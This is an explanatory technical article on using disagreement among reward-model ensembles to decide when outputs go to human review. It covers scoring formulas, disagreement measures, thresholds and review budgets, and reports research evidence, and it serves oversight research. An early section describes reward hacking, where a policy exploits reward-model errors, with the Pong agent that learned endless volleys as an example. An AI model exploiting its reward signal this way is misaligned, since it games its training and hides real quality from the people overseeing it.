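# Reward-model ensemble disagreement as a trigger for human review

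## What is a reward-model ensemble, and why might its disagreement call for a person?

Developers train a reward model on human preference data to score how good an output is. Human judgment is too slow and expensive to cover every answer a language model can produce in training, so people judge a sample, and the reward model learns to predict their judgments and scores the rest. Its scores are sometimes wrong. To look for errors without reading every output, developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, run all of them on the same outputs, and send the cases where the results conflict most to human reviewers. The ensemble's disagreement on a case is the spread of its members' judgments, and a disagreement trigger is a rule that uses this disagreement to decide when to request human review.

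### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which a person sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons over absolute scores because people gave them more consistently.

Most reward models turn those choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

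P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the reward for response A, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference, called the margin, is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts about an 82% chance that a person will choose A. In training, the penalty for each comparison is −ln of the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.20. If the person chose B, it is 1.70, and the training step shrinks the margin.

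The formula uses only the margin between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that each reward model can therefore settle on its own baseline for each prompt. Two models might give the same response rewards of 2 and 102 and still predict the same human choices. Disagreement therefore has to mean a difference in margins or preference probabilities, unless the developers have first put the raw rewards on a common scale.

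### Why high scores attract errors

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy, which is the language model being scored, writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains the policy to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, λ × KL. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

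Both procedures search for high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error that averages zero. If a response is picked at random, the error in its score is zero on average, but the error in the highest of 64 scores is positive on average, because a positive error helps a response rank first. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, since the policy can learn which kinds of response the reward model overrates and then produce more of them. Raising the reward model's score by exploiting its errors instead of improving the output is called reward hacking.

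When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the video game Pong only on comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played volleys that repeated endlessly. The comparisons from early play gave the reward model too little information about later play. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is now applied to. Eisenstein and colleagues note that optimization routinely produces it. The preference data stay fixed while the policy changes. The KL penalty slows that change but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

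### What several models can show

The members of an ensemble must be trained differently, or they would all return the same scores. Christiano and colleagues trained each reward model on a different random resampling of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, started every member from the same pretrained language model but gave each a new random final layer. For each member, they also randomly counted each comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability. To get more variety, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models for every task and model size.

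Those 25 models show why a developer might use an ensemble. On held-out comparisons from a summarization dataset, the smallest ones averaged 65.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so a developer relying on this usual test could pick any of them. Yet when the models were used to choose the best of 16 candidate summaries, two models with different pretraining picked different winners more than half the time. Some of that disagreement means little, since tiny score differences can decide between 16 similar summaries. But the models' rankings also grew less alike as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, which is harder to explain by near-ties.

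Gleave and Irving note that many settings of a model's parameters fit a finite training set about equally well but "may disagree on novel inputs". If several models fit the same data but diverge on a new case, the data are not enough to decide that case. Their disagreement can therefore trigger human review, since a person is the obvious candidate to decide it instead.

This inference is reasonable, but it is narrower than it looks. Members can agree because the data settle the case, or because most of them make a mistake in the same direction. When they disagree, the ensemble's average verdict may still be right. And people may also be unable to settle a case that the data leave open.

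That last possibility is why researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a reward model that has seen no comparisons of tax advice has high epistemic uncertainty when it scores tax advice. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. If half of all readers prefer one poem and half prefer the other, more labels won't remove the disagreement.

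A single preference probability near 0.5 cannot distinguish the two, but an ensemble can, at least in principle. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of estimating reward-model uncertainty, sets out the standard decomposition, in which the total variance of a predicted choice equals the variance between the models' probabilities plus the average of p(1 − p) across the models, where p is each model's probability. If four models all give response A a probability of 0.5, the total is 0.25, and all of it comes from within the models. If two models give 0.9 and two give 0.1, the mean is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 comes from disagreement and only 0.09 from within the models. The usual interpretation is that the first case is a matter of taste and that more labels would help in the second.

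The usual interpretation, that scores near 0.5 reflect divided taste, assumes that the ensemble's members are well trained. A reward model with no relevant training data may also give a score near 0.5, and if all four members do, their lack of data will look like divided taste.

### A committee that chooses questions

Using disagreement to decide which labels to ask for is older than reward models. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed it in 1992 as query by committee. They trained a committee of learners on the same examples, looked for an input that half the committee classified as positive and half as negative, asked for its true label, and retrained the committee.

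Their simplest illustration is a guessing game in which the learner tries to find a hidden number between 0 and 1 by naming values and hearing whether the number is higher or lower. Suppose the answers so far place it between 0.60 and 0.64. A value chosen at random falls in that range only 4 times in 100, and otherwise the learner gains nothing from the answer. The committee members must all fit the earlier answers, so their guesses lie inside the range, and so does any value that splits them evenly. With a large committee, asking about such a value nearly halves the range each time. Error then falls exponentially with the number of questions, whereas with random questions it falls roughly in proportion to one over their number.

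This result rests on three assumptions that reward models do not meet: the answers contain no mistakes, some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the true rule exactly, and each committee member is drawn at random from all the settings that fit the data. Human preference labels are noisy, there is no guarantee that a neural network can represent human preferences exactly, and ensemble members fine-tuned from one language model are far from independent draws. Even in their own simulations with a simple linear classifier, Seung and colleagues found that a two-member committee did hardly better than random questions early in training.

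Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to human preferences in 2017, in work on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and said which showed better behavior. The researchers generated about ten times as many candidate pairs as they would show, had an ensemble of three reward models predict the preferred clip in each, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and compared it with choosing pairs at random. In some tasks, selecting by disagreement made performance worse. Gleave and Irving later read the same results as showing a gain in around three quarters of the tasks. The paper's best-known figure, human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, is mostly evidence for using a reward model at all, because the version with random queries used just as few labels.

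### Improving the model and correcting the case

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement for active learning, which means choosing the labels that will most improve a model. They did not use it to catch bad behavior. By the time a person compared two clips, the agent had already played them, so the answer served only as training data for the reward model. Human review aims to get the present case right, whether or not any model learns from it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for the field, listed the two uses of uncertainty separately: requesting feedback on the most informative situations during training, and letting the agent defer to a human when uncertainty is large.

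The two uses are easy to confuse because both send disputed cases to people, but they favor different cases. Suppose 100 disputed prompts are near-copies of one another. Active learning might need labels for only a few of them, since the model could learn from those how to handle the rest. A review team that has to release 100 answers today may need to look at them all. Similarly, correcting one obscure factual error in a response might barely improve the reward model, but it could still be the most useful thing a reviewer does that day. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) calls improving a classifier and improving its review queue "different goals". Its simulations hold the classifier's decisions fixed and change only the order of the queue, so any change in the number of errors caught must come from the ordering.

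Ensemble disagreement can have some value for finding a reward model's mistakes even if it doesn't help choose training data. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to choose 4,096 training comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, and picking the ones its members disagreed on most produced no better a reward model than picking at random. In a separate test with synthetic labels, however, disagreement was weakly related to the size of the model's error. Even a weak relation can help reviewers find more mistakes than they would by checking at random.

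The recent successes of reward-model ensembles are mostly in active learning, which means choosing which examples to label. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble to choose which pairs of responses to compare, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched a conventional method trained on 200,000. The gain comes from the whole algorithm, which also updates the policy and the reward model continuously and changes the training signal. The human choices were simulated by a larger reward model trained on real feedback.

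Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, come closer to isolating the effect of disagreement. Their system sends disputed prompts to an outside judge and has the ensemble label the rest. Assigning prompts at random, at the same average rate, produced a worse policy at every shared budget, so disagreement helped choose which prompts to send to the judge. But the judge was again a reward model, and the experiment measured how good the policy became, not how many wrong labels the routing caught. Neither result shows that a person checking the most disputed outputs would find the bad ones.

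### The parts of a trigger

Any trigger needs a score, a threshold, a review budget and a rule for what happens after review. The score measures how much the ensemble's members disagree about a case. Christiano and colleagues used the variance of the members' predictions. Singhal and colleagues took each member's top response out of 20 and measured how scattered those choices were.

The threshold is the score above which a case goes to review, and the review budget is the number or share of cases that people can check. If a service produces 10,000 outputs a day and its reviewers can read 500, the threshold has to be set so that 5% of scores exceed it. If unfamiliar prompts then triple the share of scores above that threshold, the operator can either keep the threshold and have 1,500 cases to review each day, or raise it to stay within budget and release 1,000 outputs that the old threshold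 would have sent to a person.

Christiano and colleagues fixed the number of human comparisons at 700 for most of the robot tasks and 5,500 for the Atari games. Singhal and colleagues instead set a threshold for each batch of prompts, at the point that best separates the scores into a high group and a low group. The number of queries therefore varied, with about 31,500 for one small language model and 27,300 for another over the same number of training rounds. This suits training, where a few thousand extra queries cost only money. It suits human review less well, because a threshold set relative to the batch will flag some prompts in an easy batch and pass some in a very hard one.

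Designs are most often vague about what happens after review. The reviewer's verdict might replace the ensemble's, block the output, go into the next round of training, or do some combination of these. Some systems skip the person. *Judging the Judges* (2026), for example, uses an ensemble of language-model judges to supply the reward and includes a rule that drops cases on which the judges disagree. Dropping cases may be good enough for training data, but a user waiting for an answer still needs one.

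When a person makes the decision, the trigger's value depends on how well they decide. Bernardino and Aparicio note that counting the errors that reach a queue doesn't show whether reviewers correct them. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 human comparisons of article summaries and produced a model that simply copied the opening sentences. The project's researchers thought that labelers short on time had rewarded copying because it was a quick sign of accuracy.

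## How is disagreement measured and turned into a trigger?

How developers make an ensemble's members differ affects what the ensemble costs and what its disagreement can reveal.

### Making the members differ

The usual way to build an ensemble is to fine-tune one pretrained language model several times on the same comparisons, with a different random seed each time. The seed sets the starting weights of the final layer, which converts the model's internal representation of a response into a reward, and often the order of the training data. Bootstrapping also gives each member its own random sample of the comparisons. In Gleave and Irving's scheme, each comparison counts either twice or not at all for each member, so a member learns from only about half of the labels. They found that bootstrapping made no significant difference to how closely disagreement followed the models' errors.

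Either way, every member has to be trained and stored separately, and each one has to run whenever the ensemble scores a response. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), one reward model built on Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, took 51 hours to train on four graphics processors and takes up 9.34 GB. Ten of them would take about 510 hours to train and 93 GB to store.

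Varying the pretraining seed takes far more compute, because each member needs its own language model trained from scratch. Eisenstein and colleagues could do this because their largest members had only 3 billion parameters. Their ensembles were more varied as a result. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, reward models from other pretraining runs scored its picks clearly lower than models from the same run did.

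Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer resources because it freezes the language model and trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each member. The adapters take up little storage, but each one changes the computation inside the language model, so scoring a response still takes one pass through the model per member. Because of the computation this requires, *RewardUQ* tested LoRA ensembles only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, while it tested less demanding methods on models of up to 32 billion.

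LoRA members can also come out too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that random starting weights alone did not give satisfactory uncertainty estimates. They suspect this is because each adapter learns only an update to the same model. To make the members more diverse, they stack the updates into one matrix and add a training term that favors a high nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. If all members learn the same update, the stacked matrix has no more independent directions than a single member's update. Raising the nuclear norm pushes the updates apart, although different weights don't guarantee different judgments on the cases that matter.

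The design that needs the least compute runs the language model once per response and attaches several small output networks, called heads, to its representation of the response. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses heads on a frozen language model, and Singhal and colleagues put 20 heads on one encoder. Banerjee and colleagues first trained a full reward model, then froze it, added nine more heads and trained only the heads. The ten heads have 20,480 trainable weights in total. Training them took 7 hours, on top of 51 hours for the original model, and the ensemble still takes up 9.34 GB. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* that another group's design, with a shared encoder and separate linear heads, performed about as well as a full ensemble.

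That result is encouraging, but heads can match a full ensemble's performance without giving an equally useful disagreement score. Every head works from the same representation, so if the language model hasn't encoded a factual error, no head can detect it. In the *RewardUQ* tests, heads also did much better on a language model already tuned for reward modeling than on a generic one, where they did worse than LoRA adapters.

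For an ensemble of K members, the costs compare as follows.

| How members differ | Training | Storage | Language-model passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | K fine-tuning runs | K full models | K |
| Fine-tuning seeds | K fine-tuning runs | K full models | K |
| Pretraining seeds | K pretraining runs and K fine-tuning runs | K full models | K |
| LoRA adapters | K adapter runs | One model and K small adapters | K |
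| Separate heads | One run for all heads | One model and K heads | 1 |

### Why the spread of raw rewards misleads

The obvious measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the rewards that the members give to a response. For models trained on comparisons, this can be badly wrong, because of the separate baselines described earlier. If r is one reward model, another that predicts the same human choices can give the rewards

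r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) is a constant that depends only on the prompt x. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that even infinite data could not determine which of these equivalent models the training will return. A high variance in raw rewards may therefore reflect real uncertainty, or it may only mean that the members settled on different constants. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the problem also makes the median and the minimum of the members' rewards meaningless.

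Standardizing each model's rewards over a whole dataset doesn't fix this, because it removes only one constant per model and C(x) can differ for every prompt.

Ensembles of heads are especially prone to differences in baseline. *RewardUQ* and Singhal and colleagues both keep the heads from becoming alike by penalizing each one for moving far from its own random starting weights. This penalty can also preserve the heads' different baselines, because training on comparisons does not push the baselines together.

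In practice, the spread is unlikely to come only from heads adding different constants to their rewards. Banerjee and colleagues measured the variance of ten heads' rewards on four benchmark datasets and found values from about 3 to 14. They also measured the variance of the margins, which would be zero if the heads differed only by constants, and found that it was substantial too. So the heads disagreed about which response was better, and by how much. Even so, the training method they propose uses the variance of the raw rewards, which mixes that disagreement with any remaining differences in baseline.

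Measuring disagreement on margins or preference probabilities removes C(x) by construction. Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a small training penalty proportional to (r(A) + r(B))² for each pair, which pulls the two rewards toward opposite sides of zero. Rewards of 5.0 and 4.8 have a squared sum of 96.04, whereas 0.1 and −0.1 have the same margin and a squared sum of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. The penalty acts only on training pairs, so rewards can still drift on unfamiliar prompts, where margins remain the safer choice.

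Xu and colleagues avoid the constant by training a model that takes both responses at once and predicts the margin between them. Models trained on direct ratings, such as toxicity labels, don't have this problem because each rating fixes the score of a single response.

All of this assumes two responses to compare. A service that generates only one has no margin, so it needs a second response to the same prompt as a reference. The disagreement score then describes doubt about which response is better, and the members could agree perfectly on the ranking even if both responses were unacceptable.

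### The formulas

For member k, let m_k be its margin and p_k = σ(m_k) its predicted probability that a person prefers A. Let m̄ and p̄ be the averages of m_k and p_k over all K members. Three measures of disagreement follow.

Standard deviation of margins: s = √[(1/K) Σ (m_k − m̄)²]

Variance of preference probabilities: v = (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²

Jensen–Shannon disagreement: D = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

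Here H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction. It is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Gleave and Irving used the variance of preference probabilities, and Bernardino and Aparicio used Jensen–Shannon disagreement. Rearranging its definition gives

H(p̄) = average member entropy + D

This is the entropy version of the variance split described earlier, and D is the part that comes from disagreement.

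Bernardino and Aparicio also show that when the spread of margins, s, is small, D is approximately ½ p̄(1 − p̄)s². The same spread therefore gives a smaller D when the average prediction, p̄, is close to 0 or 1. This makes sense for comparisons, because moving a margin from 3.0 to 3.2 hardly changes the predicted preference, while moving it from −0.1 to 0.1 reverses it.

Singhal and colleagues measure how scattered the members' top choices are using vote entropy, −Σ q_j ln q_j, where q_j is the share of members that rank response j first. This measure ignores the size of the margins, but it works for any number of responses, and the constant C(x) can't affect it.

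Another kind of rule uses intervals. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval that extends β standard deviations on either side of its average reward, where the developer chooses β. If the intervals for A and B don't overlap, the prediction counts as confident. *RewardUQ* introduced this test to evaluate ensembles, but it can easily be turned into a trigger that sends every overlapping pair to a person. The same intervals also give a range for the probability that A is preferred to B. The upper end is calculated from the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lower end from the reverse. InfoMax, one of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested for choosing training pairs, picks the pair with the widest range.

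### Four cases with three models

Suppose an ensemble of three models scores four pairs of responses. For the first pair, the models give the rewards (2.1, 1.9), (5.0, 4.8) and (−1.0, −1.2). The raw scores differ widely between models, but every margin (the first reward minus the second) is +0.2. For the other three pairs, each model's two rewards sum to zero. The margins are +2.0, +1.8 and −2.0 on the second pair, where the verdict is split; +0.1, 0 and −0.1 on the third, which is a near tie; and +3.1, +3.0 and +2.9 on the fourth, where the models agree confidently.

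| Measure | Shifted baselines | Split verdict | Near tie | Confident agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of raw rewards for A | 2.45 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average preference for A, p̄ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation of margins, s | 0 | 1.84 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Variance of preference probabilities, v | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |
| Entropy of the average, H(p̄) | 0.688 | 0.664 | 0.693 | 0.191 |
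| Average member entropy | 0.688 | 0.380 | 0.692 | 0.191 |
| Jensen–Shannon disagreement, D | 0 | 0.285 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| Width of the probability range, β = 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Do the intervals overlap, β = 1? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The two interval rows use rewards centered on zero in every case. The standard deviations are calculated by dividing by the number of models. *RewardUQ* divides by one less, which would make each standard deviation here 22% larger without changing their order. Some entropies don't add up exactly because of rounding.

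If reviewers have time for only one case, ranking by the spread of raw rewards selects the pair with shifted baselines, even though the models make identical predictions on it. The interval methods have the same problem if the rewards aren't centered. With β = 1, the uncentered rewards give an interval of 0.9% to 99.4% for the preference probability, although all three models predict 55%.

The split verdict scores highest on the standard deviation of margins, the variance of preference probabilities and the Jensen–Shannon measure D. The near tie ranks second on the variance of preference probabilities and D, but has the same standard deviation of margins as confident agreement.

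The entropy of the average ranks the cases differently, with the near tie first, shifted baselines second and the split verdict third. An operator who used it to choose two cases for review would skip the split verdict, the only pair on which the models seriously conflict. But if the average probabilities are accurate, the ensemble's choice is wrong more often on the near tie (50%) than on the split verdict (38%). Entropy orders cases by the chance that the ensemble is wrong, whereas D measures only the conflict between its members, so an operator who wants to catch as many errors as possible can't assume that D is the better score.

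Interval overlap flags both the split verdict and the near tie. With perfectly centered rewards, the intervals overlap when the average margin is no larger than β times the standard deviation of the margins. The near tie has an average margin of zero, so its intervals always overlap, however little the models differ.

Vote entropy gives the split verdict and the near tie the same score, 0.637. In the split verdict, two models choose A and one chooses B. In the near tie, one model chooses each and the third is indifferent, so the count is again two to one however the third model's tie is broken. Singhal and colleagues add a filter that excludes any pair whose average member entropy exceeds 0.6, which for a single model corresponds to a probability between about 0.29 and 0.71. Here the filter would exclude the near tie and the pair with shifted baselines but keep the split verdict. This is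 sensible for choosing training data, but in a review system it would also hide pairs on which every model is near 0.5 because none of them has learned anything relevant.

No measure flags confident agreement, and none of them would if all three models were wrong.

### From scores to a review queue

Turning any of these measures into a working trigger takes six steps.

1. Score every case with every member, and compute the margins, the preference probabilities and the ensemble's default verdict. The operator has to decide in advance whether the verdict comes from the average margin or the average probability, because the two can conflict. Bernardino and Aparicio give the example of margins of 3, 3 and −7. Their average is negative, which favors B, but the average probability is about 0.64 in favor of A.

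2. Standardize the scores. For margins, this can mean dividing each member's margins by their typical size on a fixed set of ordinary cases, so that one member with unusually large margins doesn't dominate the ranking. The rescaled margins no longer give the probabilities that the model learned, so v and D should use the original ones.

3. Rank the cases from most to least disputed, with a random rule for ties. Some measures produce many ties. With three models and two responses, vote entropy has only two possible values. Even with 20 heads and 20 responses, Singhal and colleagues found that the heads were unanimous on at least 10% of prompts in an average batch.

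4. Set the threshold from the review budget. A live service can't wait to rank a whole day's cases, so it has to take the threshold from recent ones. If reviewers can check 2% of cases and the last 5,000 are representative, the threshold is the 100th-highest score among them. This controls the reviewers' workload. It promises nothing about the accepted error rate, which is what conformal calibration tries to control.

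5. Queue the cases above the threshold and release the ensemble's verdict on the rest. The operator also needs a rule for cases that are still waiting when a decision is due.

6. Record the human verdict next to the members' scores, the default verdict and the threshold in force. Reviewers should be able to record a tie or say that they can't decide, or the log will turn real ambiguity into false certainty. The log should also keep human labels separate from automatic ones. Singhal and colleagues retrain their ensemble only on labels from the outside judge, because training it on its own labels would gradually corrupt it.

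A new ensemble may need a period of full review before step 4 is useful. Singhal and colleagues sent the first 1,024 prompts to the outside judge without routing, because heads with random starting weights disagree for reasons unrelated to the cases.

### When the number of disputed cases changes

A fixed threshold and a fixed budget can select different cases even when they send the same number to review. Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases in the morning and 1,000 in the afternoon, and its reviewers can check 100 a day. Disagreement exceeds the threshold on 90 of the morning cases and 10 of the afternoon cases, so a fixed threshold sends those 100 to review. A fixed budget that reviews the 5% of cases with the most disagreement in each half-day sends 50 from the morning and 50 from the afternoon. As a result, 40 morning cases above the threshold go unchecked, and reviewers check 40 afternoon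 cases below it.

When the number of disputed cases rises, a fixed threshold produces a longer queue, which the operator can see. A fixed budget keeps the queue the same length and raises the cutoff instead, so the operator has to monitor the cutoff to notice the change.

Singhal and colleagues set the threshold for each batch with Otsu's method, originally a technique for separating dark and light pixels in images. For every possible split of a batch into low and high scores, the method multiplies the two groups' shares of the batch by the squared difference between their average scores, then picks the split with the largest result. Only relative differences between scores matter, so 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 split in the same place as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The method therefore flags some cases even in an easy batch.

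Over 1,476 batches of 128 prompts, this method sent between 19% and 66% of a batch to the outside judge, or roughly 24 to 85 prompts. The share rose only modestly with disagreement, from an average of 32% in the tenth of batches with the least disagreement to 44% in the tenth with the most. A review team would have to staff for large changes in workload, and the size of the workload would be only a weak signal of how hard the cases had become.

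The adaptive method may add little even in training. When Singhal and colleagues replaced it with a rule that sent the most disputed 46% of every batch, the final policies were about equally good. In a single run, sending only 15% did no worse and used 10,400 queries, compared with about 27,000 for the adaptive method. These comparisons measure the quality of the trained policy, not how many errors a reviewer would miss at 15%. Still, they suggest that developers should try a fixed share before building anything more elaborate.

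A practical compromise for human review is to set a fixed disagreement threshold, a daily limit on reviews, and an explicit rule for flagged cases beyond that limit. A low-stakes service can release those cases with the ensemble's default verdict. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, the service can hold them until a reviewer is free or decline to answer.

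## Does disagreement point to the reward model's mistakes?

A disagreement trigger is worth using only if the reward model is wrong more often on the cases it flags than on the cases it passes. There is little evidence on this. *RewardUQ* points out that most studies of reward-model uncertainty pick one method and judge it by its effect on later training. Such studies don't show whether the reward model was wrong on the cases where the ensemble disagreed.

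### A direct test on summaries

In 2022 Gleave and Irving found that choosing training comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing the comparisons whose average prediction was closest to 50% was no better than random either.

This result is weaker evidence about human review than it seems. The comparisons in the pool might all have been about equally informative, so that no selection rule could have beaten random selection. Or disagreement might have found the model's mistakes, but the labels for those cases taught the model little about other cases.

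A second experiment tested more directly whether the ensemble makes its mistakes where its members disagree. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, so if this "oracle" gave summary A a 70% chance of being preferred, 70% was the correct probability. They drew new labels from the oracle's probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data with those labels, and measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. Then they calculated the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 if ranking the comparisons by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

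The correlation was 0.25 for ensembles of three models and rose to 0.36, the highest value found, for ensembles of 42. If disagreement and error follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.36 means that the 10% of cases with the most disagreement would contain about 25% of the worst errors (the top 10% by size). With a correlation of 0.25, they would contain about 20%, and a random 10% of cases would contain 10%. Using disagreement to choose cases would therefore at least double the number of large errors that reviewers find, but even with 42 models they would miss about three quarters of them. Going from three models to 42 would take 14 times the computation and find only about another 5% of the large errors.

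Even these estimates need care, because a wrong probability can still lead to the right choice. If the ensemble gives summary A a 95% chance of being better and the oracle gives it 65%, both choose A and a reviewer has nothing to correct. If the ensemble gives A 45% and the oracle gives it 55%, the ensemble has picked the wrong summary. Yet the first error is more than ten times larger by KL divergence. The oracle also learned from the human labels, so any bias in those labels counts as correct.

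The models were also weak by current standards. The largest had about 1.3 billion parameters and matched the human label on 65% of test comparisons. Gleave and Irving extrapolated from the trend in ensemble size and guessed that ensembles with thousands of members might give good enough estimates, but running that many language models on every response is impractical.

### Confident predictions that are wrong

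*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty on newer and larger models. Two were ensembles, one with 20 small heads on a frozen language model and one with eight LoRA adapters. The third ran a single fine-tuned model 20 times, with a different random part of its final representation switched off each time. The fourth fitted one linear head and calculated the uncertainty in its weights from the training data.

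The base models were Qwen 3, general-purpose open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 3 models already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained each method on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

The main metrics use the interval test described earlier, which counts a prediction as confident if the reward intervals for the two responses don't overlap. Suppose a method gives these results on 1,000 comparisons:

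| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 600 | 50 |
| Not confident | 200 | 150 |

If every unconfident prediction goes to review, people check 350 cases (35% of the total) and see 150 of the 200 mistakes (75%). They don't see the other 50 mistakes because those predictions were confident.

*RewardUQ* combines these counts into a ranking score. With w as the share of predictions that are right, the version used in the experiments is

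score = (confident and right) / [w + 0.2(1 − w)] − (confident and wrong) / [(1 − w) + 0.2w]

where both numerators are shares of all comparisons. In the example, w is 0.8 and the score is 0.60/0.84 − 0.05/0.36, or about 0.58. At this accuracy, one extra confident mistake lowers the score as much as 2.3 extra confident correct predictions raise it.

The single linear head, which measures uncertainty without an ensemble, scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training sets. The base model mattered more than the method. Models already tuned for reward modeling were more accurate and made more confident correct predictions.

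Larger models scored better, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence in those models. As size increased, the rate of confident correct predictions rose faster than the rate of confident wrong ones fell. A developer who moves to a larger reward model should therefore expect better predictions overall, but not an equally large reduction in the mistakes that escape review.

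The predicted probabilities were reasonably accurate on average. When a method predicted an 80% preference, for example, the true frequency was typically within 10 percentage points of that. But average accuracy is not enough for a review queue. If a model gives 80% to every comparison and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers can't use its scores to decide which comparisons to check.

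The comparison provides limited evidence about disagreement, for two reasons. The width of the intervals is a choice, and wide enough intervals would remove every confident mistake by sending all cases to review. The interval test also flags near ties, whether or not the members disagree. *RewardUQ* did not include a method that ranks cases by the margin alone, so its results can't show how much the disagreement added.

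### Disagreement without mistakes

Disagreement among reward models trained in the same way is easy to find. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) first reported a wide spread of rewards from ten heads on one Gemma-2B model. In one example, a response to the question of who created Superman correctly names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster and dates the character's first appearance to June 1938, but the ten heads gave it very different rewards.

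Their benchmark results raise the same doubt on a larger scale. The ensemble picked the better response on 95.6% of ordinary chat comparisons, 81.8% of reasoning comparisons and 55.9% of safety comparisons, but only 44.5% of deliberately hard chat comparisons, which is worse than chance. If disagreement closely tracked mistakes, the spread should be clearly larger on the hard set. But Banerjee and Gopalan describe it in the same terms for all four sets, with a median variance above 3 and a mean above 4. They did not compare the spread on right and wrong verdicts, and the variance of raw rewards also includes differences in baseline, so these results only suggest that disagreement may be a poor guide to mistakes.

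Their training experiments offer indirect evidence. They trained 40 policies from GPT-2, a small language model, with a penalty for moving toward responses whose rewards had high variance, and 40 without it. A larger reward model then scored the results. The starting model averaged 0.19, the policies with the penalty 0.22, and those without it 0.34. The penalty eliminated most of the improvement, which suggests that many of the disputed responses were good.

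The later version of the work reports more favorable results. With 80 policies of each type, Banerjee and colleagues found no significant difference in average quality, but the estimated chance of a policy being worse than the starting model was 5% with the penalty, compared with 29% without it. Both results make sense if high variance marks rewards that are unreliable in either direction. A reviewer of such a case may find a bad response with too high a reward, or a good response that some of the models underrated.

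### Does disagreement beat the average model's doubt?

An ensemble also provides a simpler signal, the entropy of its average prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. A single reward model's margin provides a similar signal with much less compute. Training and running several models to find mistakes is therefore justified only if their disagreement adds information that entropy doesn't provide.

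Bernardino and Aparicio studied this with a simple mathematical model. Every simulated case has a right answer y, which is either +1 or −1, and the margin of ensemble member m is

a_m = yμ + u + ε_m

Here μ is the strength of the evidence for the right answer, u is random ambiguity that affects all members equally, and ε_m is member m's own noise. Cases are either ordinary or shifted. Each member's own noise has a standard deviation of τ₀ on ordinary cases and a larger τ₁ on shifted ones, while the shared ambiguity has a standard deviation of s on both.

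Only the members' own noise makes them disagree, so a wide spread suggests a shifted case. But the verdict depends on the average margin, and averaging M members divides the variance of their own noise by M. It does nothing to the shared ambiguity. If the average margin has size r, the probability that the verdict is wrong is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(2μr/v)), where v = s² + τ²/M

and τ is τ₀ or τ₁ depending on the type of case.

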